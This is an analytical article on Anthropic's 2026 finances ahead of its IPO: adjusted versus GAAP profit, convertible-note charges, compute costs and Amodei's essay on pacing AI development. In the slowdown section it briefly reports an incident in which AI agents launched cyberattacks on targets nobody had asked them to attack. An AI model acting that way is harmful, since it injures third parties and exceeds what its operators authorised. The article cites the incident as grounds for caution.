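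Investors would be paying mainly for growth. A $2 trillion valuation was about twice the valuation at which they had invested in May and 31 times the July run rate. 董 wrote that some expected the run rate to reach $120 billion by the end of 2026 and nearly three times that by the end of 2027. At those run rates, the multiple would fall to about 17 and then to six. A small adjusted profit could not justify $2 trillion on its own, but it made the growth more credible because it suggested that Anthropic was not simply selling Claude below cost.

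Anthropic chose to list on Nasdaq and was aiming for October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic被曝选定纳斯达克，目标10月上市* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. The choice of exchange rarely affects how a stock performs, but a Nasdaq listing is one of the conditions for joining the Nasdaq 100 index. Funds that track the index have to buy shares in its member companies regardless of those companies' accounts. The Nasdaq 100 does not require its members to be profitable, while the S&P 500, another widely tracked index, has traditionally required a profit under GAAP. An adjusted profit would not meet that requirement.

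### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On September 12, the day before the FT's story, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. The second was a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

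He was not proposing to stop training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
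- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both supported the idea. But in an interview with Fortune published the same day, Altman called an IPO at that point "ill-advised" and said OpenAI would stay private in 2026, citing the controversy over AI safety. The decision may have changed OpenAI's plans little, because it was already leaning toward a 2027 listing, according to *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026).

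### What a slowdown would do to the accounts

董 wrote that pacing could save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs but give competitors a chance to close the gap. The savings would come first, while customers kept paying for the models already on sale. In the $100 example, cutting the $30 training cost by a third would add $10 to operating income in the same quarter. That is 10% of revenue, or about $1.6 billion a quarter at Anthropic's July run rate.

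How much Anthropic would save by training less would depend on its contracts. If it had already agreed to pay for the chips, its bill would not fall, but it could use them to serve customers instead, which might be worth even more. With inference costing $20 per $100 of sales, moving $10 of compute from training to inference could support up to $50 of additional sales, if the chips suited the work and customers wanted that much more Claude. At least some of that demand probably existed, since Anthropic had been short of capacity for much of the year.

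Slowing down alone would hurt a developer later. Its model would be older than its rivals' within months, and its metered customers could switch to a better one with little notice. It would then have to cut prices or accept lower sales. A slowdown just before an IPO could therefore make a company's profits look better than they would be a year or two later. Primack mentioned a similar "cynical argument" that pacing would improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its spending on compute.

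Anthropic would lose less by slowing down if every other leading developer did the same. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That seems plausible for the companies that agreed to it, since each would keep roughly its current position. But developers outside the agreement, including those in China, could still catch up.

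None of this helps explain the Q3 forecast. The quarter was more than four-fifths over when Amodei published the essay, and the only step Anthropic took on its own was to admit evaluators, which costs very little compared with training. Its recent compute commitments also suggest it was planning to spend far more.

Within a week of Amodei's essay, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra, according to three people cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic was unwilling to fall behind while it waited for others to agree to Amodei's proposal, though a release would not necessarily break the proposal, which allowed progress to continue.

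### How investors and critics responded

Joey Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis gave one of the most favorable readings of the profit news. He said rivals would find it extremely hard to catch up if Anthropic could maintain its margins and growth, because it had secured so much compute. In July, SemiAnalysis had argued that Anthropic should go public first and put pressure on OpenAI to disclose its own finances. The firm also considered a future valuation of $6 trillion possible if Anthropic continued to perform well.

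Brookhart's argument depends on Anthropic continuing to grow. If growth slowed, the same compute contracts that would make the company hard to catch would become a heavy burden.

Many investors seemed more concerned about the slowdown. AI-related stocks fell on September 14 as people worried that the sector might grow more slowly. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought investors might not hold the calls against Anthropic. He told CNBC that the companies were not saying they would cancel an IPO, stop adding compute or stop training models.

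Primack also expected little change. His sources still thought Anthropic would go public in 2026, and he argued that the models already on the market had plenty of room to earn more. He wrote that Anthropic might even use the safety debate as a reason to list, arguing that public companies have to be more transparent. But he pointed out that it still needed the money, and that no leading AI developer could afford to stay out of the capital markets. That need is also relevant to the profit claim, because a company that generated enough cash to fund its plans would have much less reason to sell up to $100 billion of shares.

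Karpf was far more critical. He accepted that Amodei was genuinely concerned about AI but thought Amodei clearly put his commercial ambitions first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. If Anthropic's backers paid them well, they would have a stake in the company's success, and if they earned much less than the Anthropic staff working beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thought such monitoring works in banking only because the government requires it.

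On September 19, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic might postpone the IPO until after the US midterm elections on November 3. Its June accounts would expire about a week after the elections, so if it delayed beyond that, it would have to publish full Q3 accounts before it could sell shares.

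## October 2026: preliminary results, and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year

On October 14, two weeks after the third quarter ended, Anthropic gave prospective IPO investors its preliminary results. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. The company also said it had "reached profitability on an adjusted basis during the quarter", as quoted in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says It Turned an Adjusted Profit Ahead of Its Expected IPO* (2026). Based on these early numbers, the September forecast was correct.

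A week later, Reuters, citing a draft of the S-1, reported that Anthropic had lost $80.7 billion between January and June. That period includes Q2, the first of the two profitable quarters. Both reports were accurate, and almost all of the difference comes from one accounting rule.

### A thinner profit margin

Bloomberg put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for Q3 at 11%, according to newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That works out to a profit of about $1.85 billion. Its Q2 margin was 19%, for a profit of about $2.2 billion, so profit appeared to have fallen even though Anthropic sold much more.

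Between Q1 and Q2, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and the adjusted costs implied by the margins rose by about $4.0 billion, or 59 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Between Q2 and Q3, revenue rose by $5.2 billion and adjusted costs by about $5.6 billion, or $1.07 for each extra dollar.

The filed accounts were somewhat better, with an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of about 15%. That brings the $1.07 down to about 94 cents, so Anthropic still kept very little of its additional revenue in Q3. The October estimate was either cautious or based on a different treatment of some costs.

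### How much growth slowed

Quarterly growth fell from 144% in Q2 to 45% in Q3. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, so the increase in dollars is a fairer measure. It also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.2 billion.

The July run rate helps show when the slowdown happened. A run rate of $65 billion is about $5.4 billion a month. If July revenue was that much, August and September must have brought in the other $11.4 billion, an average of $5.7 billion a month, which is only 5% above July. Steady growth of about 3% a month would produce the same total, with $5.6 billion in August and $5.8 billion in September.

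Anthropic had been growing much faster before that. Its run rate rose by roughly 40% a month between the end of 2025 and May, and by roughly 12% a month between May and the end of July.

This calculation assumes that the $65 billion was July's sales times twelve. But Anthropic may have scaled up a shorter period, such as the last few days of the month. In that case July brought in less than $5.4 billion, because sales were lower at the start of the month. August and September must then have brought in more. The table compares the two readings, assuming in the second that sales grew by 12% during July.

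| | $65bn is July's sales times 12 | $65bn is the pace on July 31 |
|---|---|---|
| July revenue | $5.4bn | $5.1bn |
| August and September revenue | $11.4bn | $11.7bn |
| Monthly growth after July | About 3% | About 8% |
| Run rate at the end of September | About $69bn | About $75bn |

Growth slowed on both readings, but 3% a month compounds to about 43% a year, and 8% a month would multiply revenue by 2.5 in a year.

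The table also assumes that Anthropic based its run rate on revenue. Smalera pointed out that companies define run rate differently, and that some use bookings (orders customers have signed) instead. If Anthropic's figure included orders it had not yet delivered, July's revenue was lower and growth afterwards was faster. The $16.8 billion was also preliminary, and the filed total of $16.956 billion raises the 3% in the table to about 4%.

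Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown mainly on Anthropic's products. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, its Fable model had problems with data retention, and he found OpenAI's Astra impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth.

The product-based explanation fits another figure from October. PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, said models less than six months old generated 80% of Q3 revenue, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). If customers move to new models that quickly, one weak release can affect sales within a single quarter, and Anthropic probably could not cut its training costs for long without losing revenue.

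Nolan reported Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Closing those accounts would reduce sales, at least for a while.

After the results, Reuters reported that some investors were considering a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, down from the $2 trillion discussed in September. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%, because people already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

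### From an adjusted profit to an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.618 billion, with a loss of about $0.6 billion in Q1 and a profit of about $2.2 billion in Q2. The table below shows the steps from that figure to the net loss, using amounts reported by Franzen and by EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026).

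| January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.62bn |
| Stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions | −$2.31bn |
| **Operating loss** | **−$0.69bn** |
| Change in the value of convertible notes and similar financing | −$72.4bn |
| Non-cash charges on other financial instruments | −$8.72bn |
| Everything else | +$1.07bn |
| **Net loss** | **−$80.75bn** |

The $72.4 billion charge covers three kinds of financing: convertible notes, SAFEs and derivative liabilities. In a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, an investor pays now for shares the company will issue later. Derivative liabilities are obligations whose size depends on something else, such as the share price. In its filing, Anthropic attributes the charge mainly to the increase in its valuation.

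Franzen found the $8.72 billion in Anthropic's cash-flow statement, listed as non-cash charges on other financial instruments. He did not name the instruments, but they may include rights to buy new shares at a price fixed earlier, which would also cost the company more as its valuation rose.

"Everything else" is the amount needed to make the table add up. It is probably mostly interest on Anthropic's cash, since the company had just raised $65 billion. It could also mean that some of the $8.72 billion overlaps with another line.

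Anthropic spent about $1.04, including stock-based pay, for each dollar it earned. A reader who saw only the net loss might put the figure at about $6. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, although Franzen noted that the timing of payments helped.

Some comparisons also mixed up periods. Ehsan warned that the Q3 adjusted profit excluded a net loss of nearly $42 billion, but that loss was for 2025.

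### How a rising valuation produces a loss

The holder of a convertible note can often exchange it for shares at a price agreed at the start, so the note becomes more valuable as the shares do. Under fair-value accounting, the borrower estimates the note's value at the end of each quarter and records that amount as a debt. Any increase since the previous quarter counts as a loss, and any decrease as a gain.

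Suppose a company has 90 shares and borrows $100 through an interest-free note that can convert into 10 more shares. Investors value the company at $1,000, counting all 100 shares, so each share is worth $10 and the note is worth $100. The valuation then doubles, and the lender later converts the note into shares.

| | At the start | Valuation doubles | Lender takes shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company valuation | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
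| Value of each share | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Note recorded as a debt | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| Loss recorded at this step | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Cash paid out at this step | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Original owners' shares | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 90 of 100 |
| Value of those shares | $900 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

The company reports a $100 loss in the period when its owners' shares double in value. If it also made an operating profit of $5, it would report a net loss of $95. No cash leaves the company, because the lender accepts shares instead of repayment.

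The result looks strange because accountants revalue the note but not the company's ordinary shares. The accounts therefore show the lender's $100 gain as a loss for the company but omit the owners' $900 gain.

If the valuation then fell back to $1,000 before the lender took the shares, the company would report a $100 gain, so it could show a net profit even in a very bad quarter for the business.

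### Amazon's notes

Amazon holds Anthropic's largest convertible notes. They have $6.2 billion of principal left and can convert into as many as 1.84 billion shares, according to 董's *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, an article on Amazon's gains from the IPO. That works out to about $3.40 of principal per share.

Amazon valued the notes at $97.9 billion on June 30, almost 16 times the principal and about $53 a share. Each $1 increase in the share price adds as much as $1.84 billion to their value. capefearadvisors calculated that the shares would be worth $136.2 billion at $74 each and $152.8 billion at $83.

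Anthropic's loss on the notes roughly corresponds to Amazon's gain. Ehsan reported that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion on its Anthropic stake in Q2. This suggests that most of Anthropic's half-year charge came in that quarter, when investors raised its valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion.

OpenAI's accounts show a similar gap. Its 2025 net loss was about $40 billion larger than its operating loss, and capefearadvisors attributed the difference to revaluing convertible and preferred instruments.

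These values are estimates, because Anthropic's shares did not yet trade on an exchange. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that their valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, more than 20 times Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year. Net income is therefore a very poor measure of whether Anthropic makes money selling Claude, since a reasonable disagreement about one estimate can be larger than the operating result of the entire business.

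### The loss over nine months

The charges continued in Q3. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and about $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

The remaining $10 billion includes about $1.3 billion of operating losses, counting the $567 million loss in Q3. Other items make up the other nearly $9 billion, most of which Anthropic had recorded by June.

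Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in Q3 alone. Subtracting the half-year charge from the nine-month charge suggests that about $22 billion of this loss came from revaluing the notes and similar financing. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit excludes these items, so the Q3 net loss neither supports nor undermines its claim of such a profit.

### What the charge means for shareholders

The charge reflects a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the notes turn into shares. At the end of June, Amazon's notes were worth about a tenth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, similar to the 10 shares out of 100 in the example. If Amazon had made an ordinary loan, Anthropic could have repaid $6.2 billion plus interest, and its other shareholders would have kept that tenth.

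In exchange, Anthropic got money when it was much smaller and its future was far less certain. Whether it was a good deal depends on what other investors would have offered at the time.

The notes can convert into at most 1.84 billion shares whether Anthropic's valuation is $500 billion or $2 trillion, so a larger charge doesn't mean more dilution. The charge measures how much those shares have gained in value, and it was so large in 2026 because Anthropic's shares had become much more valuable.

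Investors who value Anthropic by multiplying the share price by the number of shares should include the shares from the notes. If they also subtract the $72.4 billion charge, as though Anthropic had spent the money, they count the same cost twice.

Mowshowitz described the notes as "already de facto converted", meaning Amazon would obviously take shares worth far more than its loan. That is a sensible way to think about the dilution, but the accounting charges may last longer. Unless Amazon waives the limit, its conversions cannot take its stake above 12% of Anthropic's shares. The share count used for that limit includes only some potential new shares. According to 董, any notes above the limit remain debt and can be converted in later quarters. Anthropic could therefore report more of these losses after its IPO if its share price rises.

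### The public S-1 leaves out the third quarter

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, making its accounts up to June 30 public. The financial statements did not cover Q3, which had ended almost four weeks earlier. The price range, the number of shares for sale and Anthropic's total compute commitments were left blank, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

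Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that the company could not have prepared full statements to S-1 standard in 26 days. He expected them in the next version. PitchBook had already calculated Q3 revenue of about $16.9 billion, very close to the final figure.

The IPO schedule also makes deliberate concealment unlikely. Anthropic was aiming to list in the week of November 16, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rijo. Its June accounts would be out of date by then, so it had to publish Q3 results before selling any shares.

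Still, the figures that the first version did include were flattering. It gave customer figures up to September 30, including more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months. It also listed net revenue retention of about 900%, as Rijo reported, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Both figures are measured over a year, so they could remain impressive even if growth had slowed sharply since July.

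Anthropic warned investors that it did not expect revenue to keep rising at comparable rates. It added that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", as quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

The public had a preliminary revenue figure and a mention of "profitability" for the most recent quarter, but no GAAP operating result. Anthropic published one a week later, on November 2, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

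## November 2026: the filed third-quarter accounts test the claim

The amended S-1 that Anthropic filed on November 2 contained its first full accounts for the third quarter. The company had an operating loss of $567 million under GAAP and an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. In September it had told shareholders to expect a second adjusted operating profit in a row, as Dina reported. That forecast was correct, but Anthropic's sales did not cover all its running costs.

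The Q3 accounts are unaudited, as Rijo noted. This is normal for quarterly figures, but outside accountants have checked them less thoroughly than the 2025 accounts.

### Results for the first three quarters

The table below shows the first nine months of 2026 in millions of dollars.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 | 33,242 |
| Operating costs | 6,398 | 10,581 | 17,523 | 34,502 |
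| **Operating income** | **−1,667** | **+974** | **−567** | **−1,260** |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% | −4% |
| **Adjusted operating income** | **−617** | **+2,235** | **+2,463** | **+4,081** |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

Rijo reported the filed revenue and operating income for Q2 and Q3. 东方财富网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026), a short Chinese summary of the filing, gives the exact adjusted profits for both quarters.

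The Q1 figures can be calculated by subtraction. Anthropic's operating loss for the nine months was $1.26 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Subtracting the Q3 loss of $567 million leaves a loss of $693 million for the first half, the same figure as in the original S-1. Anthropic made $974 million in Q2, so it must have lost $1.667 billion in Q1. The same method gives Q1 revenue of $4.731 billion, which matches the $4.73 billion that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

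*Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) gave the Q3 operating loss as $536 million. The filing gives $567 million, the only figure that fits the nine-month total, so $536 million is probably a typing error.

MarketWatch pointed out that Q2 was the only one of Anthropic's last seven quarters with an operating profit. From Q2 to Q3, adjusted profit rose by $228 million, while the GAAP result worsened by about $1.54 billion. Even adjusted profit rose by only about 4 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

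### From the operating loss to the adjusted profit

SEC rules require a company that publishes an adjusted profit in a filing to show how it differs from the nearest GAAP figure. For Q3, Anthropic added back $1.07 billion of stock-based pay and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). These costs total $3.03 billion, the whole difference between a loss of $567 million and a profit of $2.463 billion.

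The next table adds the two costs back one at a time.

| Costs left out | Q3 result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None (GAAP operating income) | −$0.57bn | −3.3% |
| Stock-based pay only | +$0.50bn | 3.0% |
| Charitable contributions only | +$1.39bn | 8.2% |
| Both (adjusted operating income) | +$2.46bn | 14.5% |

Leaving out either cost turns the loss into a profit. A reader who counts stock-based pay as a real cost, but leaves out the gift to charity because it barely reflects how the business is doing, would conclude that Anthropic made about $1.4 billion. A reader who counts the gift but leaves out stock-based pay would get about $0.5 billion.

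The excluded costs also grew quickly, from about $1.05 billion in Q1 to $1.26 billion in Q2 and $3.03 billion in Q3. They rose from 11% of revenue in Q2 to 18% in Q3, so the choice of measure mattered much more in the second "profitable" quarter than in the first.

### The donation-matching charge

The $1.96 billion charge comes from Anthropic's program of matching employees' donations to charity. It uses no cash, presumably because the company gives shares. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg had already found a large charity expense in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before the IPO, and described it as a cost to shareholders as well as a windfall for nonprofits.

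A program like this gets more expensive as a company's value rises. Suppose an employee gives 100 shares to a charity and the company promises to match them. If a share is worth $20, the company records a cost of $2,000. If it is worth $50, the same promise costs $5,000. Anthropic's valuation rose about two and a half times between February and May, so matching the same number of shares would have become much more expensive.

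The charge was more than three times the Q3 operating loss. Without it, Anthropic would have reported a second straight operating profit under GAAP, with stock-based pay counted in full.

Excluding charitable gifts, Anthropic's operating margin in Q3 was 8.2%, slightly below the Q2 margin of 8.4%, which counted all costs, including any gifts made that quarter. The donations explain the reported loss, but not why the margin failed to improve while sales grew by almost half.

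### Compute rose from 48% to 58% of revenue

Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in Q3, or 58% of revenue, according to 东方财富网. In Q2 it spent about $5.6 billion, or 48%, based on the first-half total and the May projections.

The table below divides Anthropic's costs into three groups, in cents per dollar of revenue, on the assumption that the compute figures include no stock-based pay.

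| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 71 | 48 | 58 |
| Stock-based pay and charitable contributions | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Everything else | 42 | 32 | 27 |
| Total | 135 | 92 | 103 |

"Everything else" includes cash salaries, marketing and the cloud companies' share of marketplace sales. These costs grew more slowly than sales between Q2 and Q3, so they fell by about 5 cents per dollar of revenue. Compute costs rose by about 10 cents per dollar, so the adjusted margin fell by about 5 cents, from 19% to 15% after rounding.

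Compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion in one quarter, equal to 80% of the additional revenue. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion, even after the donations.

The comparison with 2025 is much more favorable. Anthropic's spending on compute rose 382% over the year to Q3, MarketWatch reported, so it was about $2.05 billion in Q3 2025. Revenue in that quarter was $1.38 billion, so Anthropic spent about $1.49 on compute for each dollar of revenue.

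### Why Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute

Anthropic attributed the Q3 loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill for the quarter.

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher, so it would have had to order enough for Q3 2026 between January and September 2025. Its quarterly revenue during those months was between $376 million and $1.38 billion, compared with $17 billion in Q3 2026. To order the right amount, it would have had to bet on revenue growing at least 12-fold, at a time when it was telling investors not to expect a full-year profit before 2028. If sales had then grown only sixfold, it would have had to pay for a great deal of idle capacity.

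When demand turned out much higher than expected, Anthropic had to rent whatever compute was available at short notice. It said this compute costs "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion that Deutscher called a "charge" is better understood as rent than as a one-time accounting item. It is the full price of the short-term capacity, not just the extra amount Anthropic paid for ordering late.

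"Significantly more" gives no amount, so the table below shows what Anthropic's Q3 results would have been if it had rented the same capacity at long-term prices, under three assumptions about how much more it paid.

| Short-term price compared with long-term | Same capacity at long-term prices | Operating income | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% higher | $4.0bn | +$0.4bn | $3.5bn |
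| 50% higher | $3.3bn | +$1.1bn | $4.1bn |
| Twice as high | $2.5bn | +$1.9bn | $5.0bn |

Anthropic would have broken even under GAAP if short-term compute cost just 13% more than long-term compute. The true difference was probably larger, since few people would describe 13% as significant when the bill is $5 billion. If the higher price explains the entire increase in compute from 48% to 58% of revenue, short-term capacity cost roughly 50% more. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may also have rented some expensive capacity in Q2 or done more training in Q3.

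Paying the higher price could still have made sense. Anthropic's gross margin was above 80%, so it spent less than 20 cents on inference for each dollar of sales. If short-term chips cost twice as much to rent, inference on them would cost less than 40 cents per dollar of sales. Even after a cloud company took its share, Anthropic would have more money than if it had turned the customer away. The argument is weaker for training, which brings in no revenue until the new model goes on sale.

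The SpaceX contract may also account for some of the increase, because its discount covered only May and June. Zitron had predicted that compute costs would resume growing in line with revenue once the discount ended, but in Q3 they grew by about 77% while revenue grew by 47%.

That fits Zitron's prediction but does not show that the discount was the cause, because Anthropic was also due to receive more capacity from SpaceX after June. The SpaceX explanation may overlap with Anthropic's own. Either side could end the original contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic might count some or all of it as short-term.

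*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors short-term compute should become less important as its newer long-term capacity comes online. Until then, Anthropic will probably keep renting expensive capacity whenever demand exceeds what it has reserved. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, quoted by MarketWatch, thought Anthropic had used its capital efficiently so far but that taking direct control of its computing would test that efficiency.

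### Price cuts and discounts

Nolan reported that price cuts on new model versions and discounts in customer contracts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between Q2 and Q3 by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6 billion (52%) instead of $5.4 billion (47%).

The $600 million is slightly more than the Q3 operating loss, but Anthropic could not have made a profit just by keeping its old prices. Some customers would have used less Claude or moved to a competitor, and the cloud companies would have taken a share of the higher price on marketplace sales.

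The lower prices also explain part of the rise in compute's share of revenue. If Anthropic had done the same work at the old prices, compute would have been about 56% of revenue instead of 58%. Most of the increase therefore had other causes, such as the short-term contracts.

Nolan suggested that rivals' price cuts may have put pressure on Anthropic. The switch to Opus 4.7 in the spring had raised some customers' costs. If competition was now pushing prices down, the problem would last longer than the compute shortage, because Anthropic can solve a shortage with long-term contracts but can't control what its rivals charge.

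The contractual discounts, by contrast, require customers to commit to a minimum spend. That makes sales easier to predict, so Anthropic can reserve more computing capacity in advance and rent less at short notice. The discounts could therefore lower its compute costs later, even though they cost it money in Q3.

### Whether the adjustments are fair

Anthropic's definition of adjusted profit is stricter than some people had feared over the summer. It deducts training costs and all $5.0 billion of short-term compute. If Anthropic had excluded the short-term compute as exceptional, its adjusted profit would have been about $7.5 billion, with a margin of 44%.

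Anthropic deserves only limited credit for this. SEC staff have warned companies that leaving out normal, recurring cash costs can make a profit figure misleading. A company that sells AI would struggle to argue that renting computers isn't such a cost.

There is a good argument for leaving out the donations. Investors mostly look at operating profit to judge whether customers pay more for Claude than it costs to build and sell, and the size of a gift to charity does not help them judge that. The gift also depends on how much employees choose to donate and on the share price, so it could rise or fall by a billion dollars without any change in the business. Anthropic could presumably offer a smaller match in future without losing customers.

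Shareholders still pay for the gifts. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic effectively gave up about $20 million through the Q3 match. Some employees may have joined or stayed partly because of the program, and to that extent it serves the same purpose as pay. Anthropic may well continue to make large gifts because it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. Investors should probably look at donations separately but not assume that they will disappear.

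Leaving out stock-based pay is harder to defend. Anthropic regularly grants shares to its staff, and they are a large part of their pay. The expense in Q3 was $1.07 billion, or about $200,000 for each of its 5,300 employees. If Anthropic had paid the same amount in cash, it would have reduced adjusted profit.

The expense is also likely to grow. EconoTimes reported that at the end of September, Anthropic had $32.3 billion of expense it had not yet recorded for restricted stock units it had already granted. These units are promises of shares that employees typically receive over several years if they stay. Technology companies commonly spread such grants over about four years. On that schedule, the expense would average about $2 billion a quarter, almost twice the Q3 amount, even if Anthropic granted no more shares. An expense of $2 billion in Q3 would have reduced the profit before donations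 from $1.39 billion to about $0.45 billion.

The accounting charge can also understate what the shares are worth. Under GAAP, a company generally records an employee's share at its value on the day it was granted. If Anthropic promised someone a share worth $20 in February and it was worth $50 by the time they received it, the expense would still be $20.

Supporters of the exclusion can point out that the share grants use no cash and cost existing shareholders little relative to the company's value. The Q3 expense was about 0.1% of the $965 billion valuation from May, and the whole $32.3 billion was about 3%. An investor who expects Anthropic to double in value would care much more about its growth than about losing a few percent of the company to employees.

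But that is an argument about whether the shares are worth buying. Staff pay is still a cost, and operating profit is supposed to be what is left after paying it. The most useful figure for judging whether Anthropic's business covered its regular costs in Q3 is probably the $1.39 billion, which leaves out the donations and counts everything else. By that measure the business was profitable, though its margin was much lower than the 15% Anthropic reported on its adjusted measure.

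### The September claim on each measure

The table compares Q2 and Q3 on four versions of operating profit. For the middle two, the Q2 result must lie between the GAAP and adjusted figures, and its exact value depends on how much of the $1.26 billion excluded that quarter was stock-based pay.

| Measure | Q2 | Q3 | Two profits in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | +$2.24bn | +$2.46bn | Yes |
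| Leaving out charitable contributions only | +$0.97bn to +$2.24bn | +$1.39bn | Yes |
| Leaving out stock-based pay only | +$0.97bn to +$2.24bn | +$0.50bn | Yes |
| GAAP operating income | +$0.97bn | −$0.57bn | No |

Anthropic's forecast was about the first of these measures, and it was correct. It would also have been correct if the company had excluded only one of the two costs. But the company was not profitable under GAAP, so the September headlines that dropped the word "adjusted" were wrong about the third quarter, at least for readers who took "profit" to mean GAAP profit.

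Anthropic also fails the test on net income, with a net loss of $23.3 billion in Q3, mostly from revaluing its convertible notes. The company reported adjusted net income of $3.17 billion, according to 东方财富网. Adding the $21.9 billion revaluation, stock-based pay and donations back to the net loss gives a total about $1.5 billion below that figure, so Anthropic must have excluded other items too. Adjusted net income is therefore a looser measure than adjusted operating income, and weaker evidence that the business was profitable.

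It is less clear whether Anthropic knew in mid-September that it was heading for a GAAP loss. By then it had probably signed most of its short-term compute contracts for the quarter, and it could estimate its stock-based pay quite accurately. But there would have been no loss without the donation charge, and Anthropic may not have known how large that charge would be until employees had made their gifts. If it did know a loss was coming, shareholders who heard only about an adjusted profit were missing an important fact.

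The accuracy of earlier claims about Anthropic's profit also depends on the measure. In July, SemiAnalysis predicted a Q3 profit of more than $1 billion, which was too low for the adjusted result and far too high for the GAAP one. Five days before Anthropic published the Q3 accounts, Mowshowitz wrote that "Anthropic is profitable", citing the $3.9 billion of cash its operations brought in during the first half. On GAAP operating income, the company lost money in both the first half and Q3.

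The Wall Street Journal had reported in May that Anthropic might not remain profitable for the full year, and this was still uncertain after the Q3 results. To finish 2026 with a GAAP operating profit, Anthropic would have to earn more than $1.26 billion in the fourth quarter, which would be its best quarter so far. On the adjusted measure, it could lose up to $4 billion that quarter and still report a profitable year.

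## Cash, reserves and $895 billion of commitments

According to the Financial Times, Anthropic meant its September message to ease worries about cash burn. An adjusted profit could not ease them on its own because it does not measure cash. The filed accounts were more reassuring, as they showed that Anthropic's operations brought in about $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. But the company had also signed about $895.4 billion of spending commitments, which it can meet only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money.

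### Cash from operations in 2026

| Billions of dollars | First half | Q3 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | +1.6 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| GAAP operating income | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Cash from operations | +3.9 | +2.6 | +6.6 |

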